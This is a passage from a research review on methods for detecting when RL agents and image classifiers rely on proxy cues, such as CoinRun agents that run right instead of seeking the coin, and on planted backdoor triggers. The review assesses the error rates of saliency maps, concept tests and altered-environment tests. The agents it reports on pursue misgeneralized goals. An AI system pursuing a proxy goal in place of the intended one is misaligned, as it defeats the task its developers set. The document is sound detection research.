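Recent work tries to make saliency maps less dependent on a viewer's impression. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add up the saliency on each object and average it over 50 fixed images to get a profile, such as the share of saliency on the ball, the paddle and the bricks. They repeat the measurement on the same images throughout training, so any change in the profile must come from the network's weights and not from the size or colour of the objects.

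In Breakout, researchers trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. The DQN and QR-DQN agents had about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for the A2C and PPO agents. When the researchers changed the bricks' colour, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all of their reward, while the others played about as well as before. Changing the score display and the wall above the bricks, which affected a similar number of pixels, made no measurable difference to any of the algorithms.

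This is better evidence than looking at a few maps, because the profile corresponded to a difference in behaviour and the second change served as a control. Beylier and colleagues also reproduced the results with other types of saliency map. But the bricks are a legitimate part of the game, so the test showed reliance on their colour, not pursuit of the wrong goal.

Their second experiment comes closer to testing for a proxy. They built a version of Pong with an extra ball that earned no reward, and the trained agents' saliency maps still showed some saliency on it. They then gave 20 agents 100 trials each in which the agent could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the rewarded ball, which had more saliency, but sometimes chose the unrewarded one. Swapping the balls' colours did not change the agents' preferences.

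A third experiment used a simulated arm that had to press one of four buttons. The buttons never moved, and the agents' saliency was higher for inputs about the arm's own position than for visual inputs. The researchers suspected that the agents had learned fixed movements instead of looking for the buttons. New agents trained with moving buttons had more saliency on the buttons, which fits this suspicion. But the new task was also much harder, and the agents averaged −4.5, compared with 76.4 for the original task. Moving the buttons for the original agents would have tested their reliance on fixed positions more directly.

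A profile can include only the objects that researchers choose to label. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that profiles may miss relations such as distance and speed. "Go right" would be similarly hard to label, and tracking saliency over time doesn't solve this problem.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes work in which agents' saliency maps became more like human visual attention as training progressed. This similarity is reassuring only if an agent following the proxy would have to look somewhere different from people doing the intended task. But in CoinRun's training levels, a person seeking the coin and an agent running right both have reason to attend to the obstacles ahead.

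None of these studies reports a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for detecting reliance on a proxy across a set of agents. Beylier and colleagues' 40 Breakout agents come closest to providing the necessary data, since some depended heavily on the bricks' colour and others did not. One could flag every agent with more than 40% of its saliency on the bricks and count the errors. But in that experiment, an agent's training algorithm would predict whether it depended on the colour about as well as the map did. A fair trial would use agents trained with the same algorithm, only some of which relied on the cue, and judges who did not know which ones did.

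## Blind trials on image classifiers with planted cues

Researchers have run blind trials on image classifiers, which assign a label to a single image. A team can train hundreds of classifiers, some of them on images with a planted cue, and count a detector's errors on the classifiers trained with and without the cue. Two studies from 2022 did this and reached seemingly conflicting conclusions. Adebayo and colleagues found that people mostly could not use explanations to identify the models that relied on a cue, but Cardozo and colleagues trained a program that often could.

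### Planting a cue and confirming that a model uses it

Adebayo and colleagues trained classifiers on three tasks: estimating age group from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and identifying dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background as a cue in the images of a single class. They trained five models of each kind, with different random seeds.

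To measure reliance, they defined a "spurious score". It uses images that lack the cue and that the model does not assign to the cue's class, which is called j here:

spurious score = P(model predicts j once the cue is added | it predicted another class before)

Suppose a model assigns 200 X-rays to age groups other than the tag's, and adding the tag moves 180 of them to the tag's group. The model's score is 180/200, or 0.9, which is above the 0.85 cut-off for faulty models. Sound models had to score below 0.1 for every class and all three cues, but they might have used some other shortcut, as might TrojAI's clean models.

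### Similarity scores for heatmaps

The researchers then tested whether explanations revealed the cue, starting with four kinds of gradient-based heatmap. They compared pairs of heatmaps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for two random ones.

| Measure | Heatmaps compared | What a high value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Known cue | Faulty model on an image with the cue; ideal map highlighting only the cue | The map reveals the cue to someone looking for it |
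| Cause for concern | Faulty and sound models on an image without the cue | Nothing would alert someone who has no images with the cue |
| False alarm | Faulty and sound models on an image with the cue | A sound model looks faulty |
| False alarm, cue-only version | Sound model on an image with the cue; ideal map highlighting only the cue | A sound model appears to use the cue |

For the hospital tag, the average values across the three tasks fell in these ranges:

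| Heatmap | Known cue | Cause for concern | False alarm | False alarm, cue-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.51–0.71 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.46–0.59 | 0.42–0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.49–0.76 | 0.33–0.41 | 0.47–0.64 | 0.48–0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47–0.79 | 0.35–0.39 | 0.45–0.68 | 0.41–0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.76–0.88 | 0.64–0.75 | 0.68–0.73 | 0.61–0.81 |

Values in the last column range from 0.41 to 0.81, even though these models did not use the tag. These values are similarities between images, so 0.41 does not mean a tester would wrongly flag 41% of sound models.

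A tester has to tell faulty models' maps from sound models' maps, so the gap between the known-cue value and the cue-only false-alarm value is more informative than either value alone. Across the 12 combinations of heatmap and task, the known-cue value ranged from 0.05 below the false-alarm value to 0.21 above it. The low end came from plain gradients on dog breeds, where the sound models' maps resembled the cue-only map more (0.76) than the faulty models' maps did (0.71).

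Guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network, had the highest known-cue values but also the highest false-alarm values. It would have looked like the best method if the researchers had tested only faulty models. Earlier research had found that methods of this type depend little on a network's later layers, a weakness Huber and colleagues also found in their Pac-Man maps.

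The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Three of the four methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity by the researchers' rule of thumb. The faulty models' maps may have looked suspicious even without the tag, or maps may differ this much even between two sound models trained from different seeds. The reported measures do not include a comparison between sound models, so either explanation is possible.

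Heatmaps did worst on the blurred background. The known-cue values were only 0.13 to 0.35, so even a tester who suspected the blur would have had trouble confirming it.

### Concepts and training examples

Adebayo and colleagues also tested concept activation, which measures how much a class depends on a concept that the tester chooses. To test for hospital tags, the tester collects images that contain tags and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations in some layer from those of other images. The classifier's weights give a direction v for the concept. If h is the layer's activity and fₖ is the network's score for class k, the sensitivity to the concept is

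∇ₕfₖ · v

A positive value means that the score for class k rises when the activity moves towards "tag". This method distinguished faulty models from sound ones for the tag and the stripes, but not for the blur. It also seemed to give fewer false alarms than heatmaps.

However, the tester has to think of the cue first. When the researchers tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between faulty and sound models. They also tried a version that finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

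The third kind of explanation, training-point ranking, lists the training images that most influenced the model's result on a test image. It estimates how much the error on the test image would change if each training image counted for more. When a faulty model receives a tagged X-ray, tagged training images appear at the top of the list. This reveals the fault only if the tester chooses a tagged X-ray and notices the pattern. A common quality measure for such lists, the share of top images that belong to the test image's class, was higher for faulty models, so a tester relying on it could trust a model more because of its fault.

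### The study with 200 participants

To find out whether people could use these explanations, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They told one group about possible misleading cues and did not tell the other. The table gives the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
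|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants who did not know about the cue did not conclusively reject the faulty model with any of the methods, though the explanations lowered their median rating of it from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. With training-point ranking, they gave the sound model a 3 as well, so that explanation may simply have made them more cautious.

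Among participants who knew about the cue, only those who saw concept activation rejected the faulty model. This method tests the cue by name, so they did not have to find it in a picture. The median stayed at 3 for participants who saw heatmaps, even though they knew what to look for.

These are medians, so they don't give the share of participants who would have rejected a faulty model or a sound one. Only 51 participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field, so the results are better evidence about a general audience than about the specialists who would inspect a model before deployment.

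### A program that reads the explanations

Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program. Their cues were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe and noise over the whole image. For each cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound classifiers to recognise simple shapes. They trained the judge on 70 of each and tested it on the other 30 of each.

The program's accuracy on unseen models is the Explainer Divergence Score. The name comes from a result in information theory. If the judge is as good as possible, its average loss in bits is

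loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the faulty models' explanations and the sound models' explanations. D is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. In practice, the judges fell short of this ideal and their loss was difficult to estimate, so the researchers reported accuracy instead.

| Explanation | dSprites (flat shapes) | 3dshapes (rendered solids) |
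|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (integrated gradients) | 72% to 83% | 99% to 100% |
| Influential training examples | 80% to 89% | 68% to 87% |
| Concepts extracted from the network | 71% to 74% | 57% to 72% |

All the explanations therefore contained some information about whether the model relied on the cue. The best type of explanation depended on the images, so the results do not support a general ranking of methods.

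The researchers also made artificial explanations to compare their score with the measures of Adebayo and colleagues. Heatmaps of pure noise had a known-cue value of 0.965, and perfect heatmaps had a value of 1, so that measure barely separated a useless method from an ideal one. The program's accuracy was 51% on the noise and 82% on the perfect heatmaps. The accuracy on perfect heatmaps was below 100% mainly because a faulty and a sound model would produce the same map for images that lacked the cue and came from other classes. A tester who uses the right images may therefore be able to judge every model correctly even with an accuracy of 82% per explanation.

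The two studies' findings are compatible because the program was trained for the task and the participants were not. The program learned from the explanations of 140 models, each labelled as faulty or sound, while the participants had to decide whether an explanation looked reasonable. On 3dshapes, the program judged at least 98% of heatmaps correctly, even when the image lacked the cue and came from a class that had never contained it. These heatmaps therefore contained information that the program could use, although Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in them that a person could use.

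Nobody described the cue to the program, but its labelled examples came from models with the same cue as the models in the test, so the result does not show that the program can detect reliance on unknown cues. A developer who could supply such examples would already know the cue and could add it to some images to see whether the predictions changed. The program may also have responded to other effects of training on altered images rather than to reliance on the cue.

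The sample of models is still small. On 3dshapes with the square, the program was right about essentially every explanation, which implies that it would flag none of the 30 sound models in the test. Even then, the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate would be about 10%.

### Error rates for whole models

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, came closer to the decision that a developer has to make. They trained 12 normal image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds, and collected 24 abnormal ones. They then measured how much each model's explanations differed from the normal models' explanations, relative to the normal models' own variation. With z as a model's explanation of an image and z₁ to z₁₂ as the normal models' explanations, the score is

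A = (average of d(z, zᵢ)) / (average of d(zᵢ, zⱼ) over pairs of normal models)

where d measures how different two pictures look. This supplies the comparison between sound models that the cause-for-concern values lack. The researchers averaged A over 50 images and flagged a model only if it scored higher than all 12 normal ones.

Four of the abnormal models were trained on images with the number of the correct class printed in the corner. Six had backdoors, also called trojans. Another four were trained without one class of images or with people's faces blurred.

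| Method | Printed class number | Backdoor | Missing class or blurred faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 4 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2 of 4 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 1 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| Caricatures | 1 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 |

(Grad-CAM highlights broad regions using the last convolutional layer. A caricature is a synthetic image that exaggerates what a layer responds to.)

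Integrated gradients caught all four models with the printed number, but with so few models the 95% lower bound on the hit rate is only 47%. Integrated gradients and caricatures together would have caught all ten models in the first two columns, though nobody would have known to choose that pair before seeing the results.

The false-alarm rate on the 12 normal models is zero by design, because their highest score set the threshold. If a new normal model were equally likely to rank anywhere among them, it would have a 1 in 13 chance, or about 8%, of scoring highest and being flagged. The true rate could be higher, because the formula as written includes each normal model's zero distance from itself, which lowers its score, and therefore the threshold, by about a twelfth. This effect was probably small, since no method flagged any of the four models in the last column, which were close to normal.

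Flagging a model as abnormal also reveals little about what is wrong with it. The researchers tested whether each method could identify the images on which an abnormal model behaved differently. For the model that had seen a printed number on every training image, integrated gradients scored 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing. That model is the closest match to the CoinRun agent, whose proxy was present in every training level.

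*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) reports both kinds of error and also identifies the cue. The researchers trained five classifiers on clean data and five on data where a second sound accompanied the target, such as laughter with applause. Four of the classifiers trained on paired sounds did significantly worse without the second sound, so the researchers counted them as having learned the shortcut. The fifth, trained on dogs with ticking clocks, did not do significantly worse.

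Their method finds the moments in a recording that most affect the prediction and silences the rest. Six audio-language models describe what remains, and a language model condenses the descriptions of 30 recordings from each into five concepts. A concept is kept if it appears in the results for at least three of the six. The shortcut was among the kept concepts for three of the four faulty models and for none of the six others. For the remaining faulty model, which used wind to recognise birds, the method produced only "continuous sound".

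With so few models tested, the hit rate could be as low as 25% and the false-alarm rate as high as 39% (95% bounds). The false-alarm count also includes only reports of the planted sound. For the clean applause model, the method reported "crowd noise", "beep" and "explosion". Bolaños and colleagues found crowd-related labels on 21 of the 30 applause clips, so "crowd noise" may be a shortcut that nobody planted. They attribute "explosion" to the language models misidentifying applause. A developer who didn't know which cues were planted would have had to investigate all three reports.

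*Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) reports similar results for time-series classifiers. Its method detected 79% of the planted shortcuts and raised no false alarms on data sets without shortcuts.

### Searching for cues without being shown them

Heatmaps can highlight a cue only if the tester has an image that contains it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) compared heatmaps with methods that construct images from scratch to provoke a given output. They planted 12 triggers in an image classifier. Four were small patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the network answer "bullfrog". Four were styles applied to the whole image, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork that made the network answer "cicada".

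The researchers first ran 16 heatmap methods on images containing the patches and measured how well each heatmap matched the patch's location. Only occlusion, which covers part of the image and measures the change in the output, consistently beat a simple edge detector that doesn't use the network. A heatmap that outlines an object may therefore reflect the object's sharp edges more than the network's reliance on it.

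For the nine methods that construct images, 1,000 people saw the results and tried to pick the real trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method averaged more than 50%, and none worked for the style triggers. Showing the output of all nine together gave the best average, though not by a statistically significant margin.

These percentages are closer to hit rates than the similarity values are, but the test was easier than real inspection in some ways. Participants knew that a trigger existed, and the right answer was among the choices they saw. Casper and colleagues also note that planted triggers tend to produce unusually strong associations. Every network in their survey had triggers, so the results can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate.

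*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) replaces the human tester with an AI agent and tests it on a larger benchmark of 130 vision models built with 18 types of reliance. One of these models is a bird detector that favours beach backgrounds. The agent proposes a cue, generates or edits images to test it, and revises its explanation if the model's responses do not fit. This resembles testing in altered environments more than reading a heatmap. The agent also found dependencies in widely used models, such as CLIP's reliance on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers.

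The agent did much worse when either of two cues was enough. It found both cues in four of the five models that required both, but in only one of the five where either sufficed, probably because it stopped after finding the first. These samples are small, but the pattern matters for trained agents because the coin and the end wall in CoinRun may be redundant cues of this kind.

Li and colleagues built each model by joining an object detector to a second detector that lowers the score when the cue is missing. They therefore know exactly what each model relies on, but the models did not learn this reliance in training. All 130 models rely on a cue, so these trials, like AuditBench, would not penalize a method that always reported one.

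Other methods search for suspicious predictions within a single model. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that use both an image and a text, and flags a prediction if its balance between the two is unusual for that model. The ROC-AUCs of 0.987 and 1.000 are excellent, but they measure how well the method separates predictions, not models. The planted shortcuts also appeared in only 2% or 6% of inputs. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that common shortcuts may look typical, which would make it much harder to detect a proxy that is present throughout training.

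Grouping heatmaps automatically has a related weakness. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that a popular tool for this performs poorly when features are complex or when very few examples lack the cue. Without known answers, no one can tell how well such a search worked. Dammu and Shah (2023), in *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts*, flagged 35% to 40% of test images as potential cases but left checking how many were real to future work.

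### From classifiers to agents

The basic design would work for agents. Researchers could train 100 CoinRun agents with the coin always on the right and 100 with it in random places, confirm each agent's reliance on the proxy by moving the coin, and give the unlabelled networks to an inspector. At 200 million steps per agent, training would take 40 billion steps, or 20 times as many as Hilton's team used for one agent. That is a lot of compute but feasible, and smaller environments would need less.

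The cautions from the classifier results probably also apply to agents, because many agents use the same kind of convolutional network and the same methods produce their heatmaps. An inspector who has never seen a sound agent's map should not assume that a highlighted object explains the behaviour. The hint-pixel agents are more encouraging, since the control agents' maps looked clearly different from theirs.

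The error rates from these trials do not apply to agents. A classifier makes one decision per image, whereas an agent makes hundreds in an episode, and most of them may be the same whether it follows the proxy or the goal. An inspector therefore has to choose which moments to examine and how to combine the findings into a verdict.

An agent's actions also affect what it sees next. Adding a tag to an X-ray leaves the rest of the image unchanged, but moving the coin can send the agent down a different path, where every observation may differ. A program trained to recognise faulty agents from their heatmaps could then learn to recognise the places they visit instead of their faults. Showing all the agents the same recorded observations, as Beylier and colleagues did with fixed images, would prevent this. For an agent with memory, the recordings would have to include the preceding frames.

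Cues with no pixels of their own, such as "go right", are the hardest to transfer. Such a cue has no ideal heatmap, so neither the known-cue measure nor the cue-only false-alarm measure applies. Concept activation would need example images of "right", but CoinRun's training levels do not separate these from images of the coin. The most similar planted cues are the blurred background and the whole-image styles, which have no distinct object to highlight. Heatmaps and concept activation did poorly on the blur, and none of the image-constructing methods recovered a style.

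## Tests in altered environments

A tester who suspects that an agent relies on a proxy like "go right" can move the coin and watch where the agent goes. This test measures reliance directly and doesn't require access to the agent's network. The tester can still reach a wrong conclusion by misinterpreting the behaviour or by not thinking to test the cue the agent relies on.

### Testing for a suspected cue

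The tester builds levels in which the suspected cue and the intended goal call for different actions, changing as little else as possible. The agent plays many episodes, and the tester records how often it reaches the goal. This rate needs a baseline, because an agent can reach the goal by accident.

An agent can collect the coin in most CoinRun levels without seeking it, even when the coin is placed at random. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent with the coin always on the right and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A policy that picked at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down and to the right, without using the screen as input, collected it in 55.50%.

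The gap of 3.63 percentage points is about 12 standard errors, so chance does not explain it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained agent collected more coins simply because it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck. Its behaviour fits this explanation. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

A good baseline policy should therefore have the agent's skills and differ only in being unable to see the goal. Langosco and colleagues' invisible-coin baseline comes closer to this. They also counted an episode as misgeneralization only if the agent missed the coin and reached the end of the level, which excluded episodes where the agent died on the way.

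The tester also needs to know how well a sound agent would do, since some altered levels may be impossible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues take this rate from agents trained only on levels where the proxy and the goal usually conflict. If a blind agent reaches the goal at rate b, a sound agent at rate s and the tested agent at rate g, a simple measure of soundness is

(g − b) / (s − b)

which is 0 for an agent that ignores the goal and 1 for a sound one. Suppose b is 55%, s is 95% and g is 65%. The result is 0.25, so the agent behaves much more like the blind agent than the sound one, even though it reaches the coin in most levels.

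The number of episodes needed depends on the size of the effect. Langosco and colleagues' agent chose between a yellow gem and a red line in 102 runs. The resulting rate of 89% had a standard error of about 3 points, which is precise enough for such a strong preference. Detecting a gap as small as 3.63 points in CoinRun would take about 2,900 levels for each policy to have an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level.

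### CoinRun agents trained with some random coins

Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. Placing it randomly in just 2% of levels greatly reduced misgeneralization, and higher shares reduced it further. A series like this can also be used to check other detection methods, because a good measure of reliance on the proxy should fall as the share rises.

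Developers should not treat 2% as a safe threshold in general. As Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out, the CoinRun series included no shares between zero and 2%, so the threshold there may be lower. In their own grid worlds, the threshold varied with the task. With standard training, keys and chests and the corner maze each needed roughly 10% revealing levels, but 1% was enough when the proxy was a dish that the cheese usually sat on. In Langosco and colleagues' maze, agents kept using location as a proxy until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large region.

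Reliance can also vary from place to place within one environment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made 122 levels of a single maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. Some agents reached the cheese when it was in one part of the maze but not when it was elsewhere. Agents whose training included more levels with displaced cheese succeeded at more positions. A tester who tried only a few positions could therefore approve an agent that fails in the rest of the maze. This test used only one random seed per training method, so it shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is.

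### Colour, shape and random seeds

The agents' choice between the gem and the line seemed to suggest that they follow colour rather than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes to investigate why (*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

The researchers first found a flaw in the original test. The game shrinks its image to 64 by 64 pixels before the agent sees it, which made line objects invisible about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time. The agent may sometimes have chosen the gem because it could not see the line. They therefore built a simpler version with small mazes, no dead ends and objects in pure colours that stayed visible. Training each agent took 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, which made it practical to train hundreds.

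Researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, and tested each one on the same 1,000 new mazes. An agent heading for one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so they treated a choice rate of 80% as a full preference. To distinguish agents with an unusual preference from agents that could no longer navigate, they also measured how long agents took to reach an object. A trained agent took about 4 steps, and a random one took about 96.

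Most agents still strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line. When the researchers used a green line instead, many agents chose the line, while others kept choosing the gem. This is probably because the image stores red, green and blue values separately, and yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to detect a yellow line through either channel. An agent that uses the green channel detects both the green line and the yellow gem, and the line also has the right shape. For an agent that uses the red channel, the green line is hard to detect and the gem stands out.

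To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on a plain black background. These agents split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green one, although many had no strong preference. An agent's colour-channel preference, measured by its choice between the red and green lines, accounted for a little over half of the variation in its choice between the red line and the yellow gem (R² = 0.56). One agent preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape as well.

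The apparent general preference for colour was thus largely an arbitrary choice of channel, which could differ between two runs of the same training procedure. Some differences between agents were also very rare. The researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested each on 11 different pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than a random agent when both objects were lines in a single colour channel.

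A test result is therefore good evidence about the agent tested and weaker evidence about others from the same training procedure. If one agent in 512 has an unusual preference, a tester who examines 100 agents has an 82% chance of finding none with that preference. A developer who retrains a certified agent should test the new one, even if only the random seed has changed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that explanations of a model's behaviour may also no longer hold after retraining.

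### Mapping preferences over many objects

Brown and Young tested preferences more systematically. They combined four colours and six shapes into 24 objects, which gives 276 possible pairs, and ran 27,600 episodes per agent, 100 with each pair. In each episode, they recorded which object the agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps.

To check whether the choices were coherent, they gave each object a score and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

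P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Some of the errors probably involved pairs where the agent had almost no preference, since a choice rate based on 100 episodes has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. A tester can therefore use 24 scores to summarize 276 tests and predict many choices that nobody has tested.

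Averaging the scores of all objects that share a feature gives an estimate of how much the agent values that feature. These averages are the basis for the finding that shape outweighs colour. Of the individual features, crosses had the strongest influence and black had the weakest.

Brown and Young then predicted these preferences from an agent's training history alone. Their model represents the agent by just ten numbers, w, one for each colour and shape. A matrix S sets how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how far training on one feature affects others. If φ lists an object's features, with 1 for each feature it has and 0 for the rest, its value to the agent is φ · Sw. Training on a goal raises that goal's value to a fixed level, 1/τ. If all values start at zero, another object with features φ′ ends up with the value

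(1/τ) × (φ′ · SSᵀφ) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²

Suppose τ is 1 and S is a diagonal matrix with entries of 2 for shapes and 1 for colours. After training on a red cross, the red cross has a value of 1, a blue cross 0.8 and a red ring 0.2, so this simplified agent would favour the blue cross over the red ring. If the agent then trains on a second goal, the calculation starts from the values left by the first, which is how the model accounts for old preferences that persist.

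The real model used 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents in an extended data set, although each agent's network had 4.8 million parameters. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained on one task, it also predicted the preferences of agents trained on two tasks. A developer could use such a model to decide which proxies to test first.

The model cannot replace the tests. It makes the same prediction for two agents with the same training history, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that such agents can have different preferences. Brown and Young could not measure this variation because they trained one agent per history. They also needed data from many tested agents to fit the model. They used one network architecture, one training algorithm and one kind of maze. The model has no feature for an object's position, so it could not predict a preference for the top-right corner.

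### Separating a wrong goal from incompetence

False alarms in altered environments come mainly from agents that fail through incompetence rather than reliance on a proxy. An agent that misses a relocated coin may have run to the end of the level, or it may have fallen into a pit it never learned to jump. Counting deaths separately and measuring how long the agent takes to reach any object, as in the studies above, identifies many of these cases.

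A more formal approach comes from *Agents and Devices* (2018), which treats every system as describable in two ways. An agent pursues a goal, while a device responds mechanically to its inputs, following rules such as "if there is a wall ahead and the last move was left, go up". The test compares how well the two descriptions fit a path that the system took. Langosco and colleagues write this as

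P(path | agent) = Σ P(path | goal R) × P(R), summed over possible goals

P(path | device) = Σ P(path | rule d) × P(d), summed over possible rules

where P(R) and P(d) are the probabilities given to each goal and rule in advance. If the two descriptions are equally likely to begin with, the probability that the system is goal-directed is P(path | agent) divided by the sum of the two.

The test used a small grid world where each possible goal was to reach a particular accessible square. The table shows the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better fit.

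| Behaviour | Fit as an agent | Fit as a device | Probability of being goal-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old place after the goal moves | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck after the starting point moves | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal from anywhere, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test correctly identified the incompetent behaviour. It did not distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one with the right goal, because both are goal-directed, so a tester must also check whether the agent earns the intended reward. The same calculation can rank the possible goals by how well they explain the agent's path, which could reveal the proxy.

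Four kinds of behaviour in one grid world are enough to illustrate the test but not to estimate its error rates. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful prior probabilities over goals are hard to choose and that the sums quickly become intractable in large environments. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that the original method had been tested only in small grid worlds. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a different measure of how far a system can be seen as optimizing a goal, and suggests that deep neural networks could make this measure practical at larger scales. For a game like CoinRun, the simpler checks are more realistic for now.

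### Making a game easier

Testers can also reduce false alarms by making the altered environment easier than the original. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) introduced HackAtari, a set of more than 224 variations on 33 Atari games. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, one variation stops all the cars. In Kangaroo, another removes the monkeys and falling coconuts. These changes may expose reliance on a cue nobody had considered, because they don't target one suspected cue.

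The researchers ran an online study with about 130 people to check whether the changes made the games easier. Each participant practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a variation for 15 minutes each. People did better on the variation in 13 games, slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed.

The trained agents mostly performed worse. IMPALA, which was the most robust of the deep-learning agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games, though its average over a broader set of variations was still above human level. Agents that applied decision trees to a list of objects did better, losing less than 30% on 9 games.

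These results show that high scores often depend on features that people don't need. But 10 out of 15 is not a representative failure rate, because Blüml and colleagues deliberately chose variations on which most agents did worse. The human results rule out only one kind of false alarm, by showing that the new games were not harder for people. An agent could still fail on Freeway because it has never seen a stationary car, without pursuing any wrong goal. The drop in score is a reason to run more specific tests, such as hiding the opponent's paddle in Pong.

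Recent software makes such tests much faster. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games to run on graphics processors. Unlike the earlier software, the new versions let testers edit the games' rules directly, for example by moving the ladders in Kangaroo. Agents trained on 15 of the original games usually did worse on modified versions, including simplified ones. Training an agent from images for 100 million steps took less than an hour on one graphics processor. At that speed, the 40 billion steps needed for a trial with 200 CoinRun-like agents would take about 400 hours.

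Delfosse and colleagues caution that some modifications are not meaningful tests because they change the game's objective or its best strategy, so a sound agent could also lose points. They recommend reporting changes to appearance, rules and reward separately. Neither study included agents known to be sound, so neither gives a false-alarm rate.

### ReCCoVER

Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, developed a method that looks for reliance on misleading cues without the tester naming one in advance. It works on agents that observe a short list of features rather than an image, and has four steps:

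1. Find the agent's critical states. These are states with a higher estimated future reward than every state the agent can reach in one step, such as the moment before it completes a task.
2. Train comparison policies that can see only some of the features. A single network learns all of them by practising with different features hidden.
3. Start from each critical state and force one feature to take a different value, which breaks its usual correlation with the others. Keep the altered state only if it is new to the agent. The novelty score is 1/√n for a state that the agent has visited n times, and 1 for one it has never visited. With the threshold of 0.9 that they used, only states visited at most once qualify.
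4. Run the agent and the comparison policies from the altered state for a few steps. Flag the critical state if a comparison policy does much better than the agent.

The comparison policies help prevent false alarms. If forcing a feature has made the task impossible, all the policies will fail and the method will not flag the state. If a policy that does not receive some feature as input succeeds where the agent fails, that feature was probably misleading the agent.

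Gajcin and Dusparic tested this on a taxi task in which an agent picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. They added a passenger description that was highly correlated with the destination. To create a faulty policy, they randomized the destination feature during training, so the agent had to rely on the description.

The method found 16 critical states and tried an average of 8.81 altered versions of each. It flagged the 4 states in which the taxi was about to drop off the passenger at one of the four possible destinations. In the other 12, the taxi was about to pick up the passenger and the destination did not yet matter, so these were not misses. The researchers then trained a corrected policy that used the destination after picking up the passenger, and the method flagged none of its critical states.

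In the second environment, a car had to obey a traffic light, but the faulty policy copied the vehicle ahead. The method flagged one of the faulty policy's two critical states, in which the light was red and the vehicle ahead drove on. It did not flag the corrected policy's only critical state.

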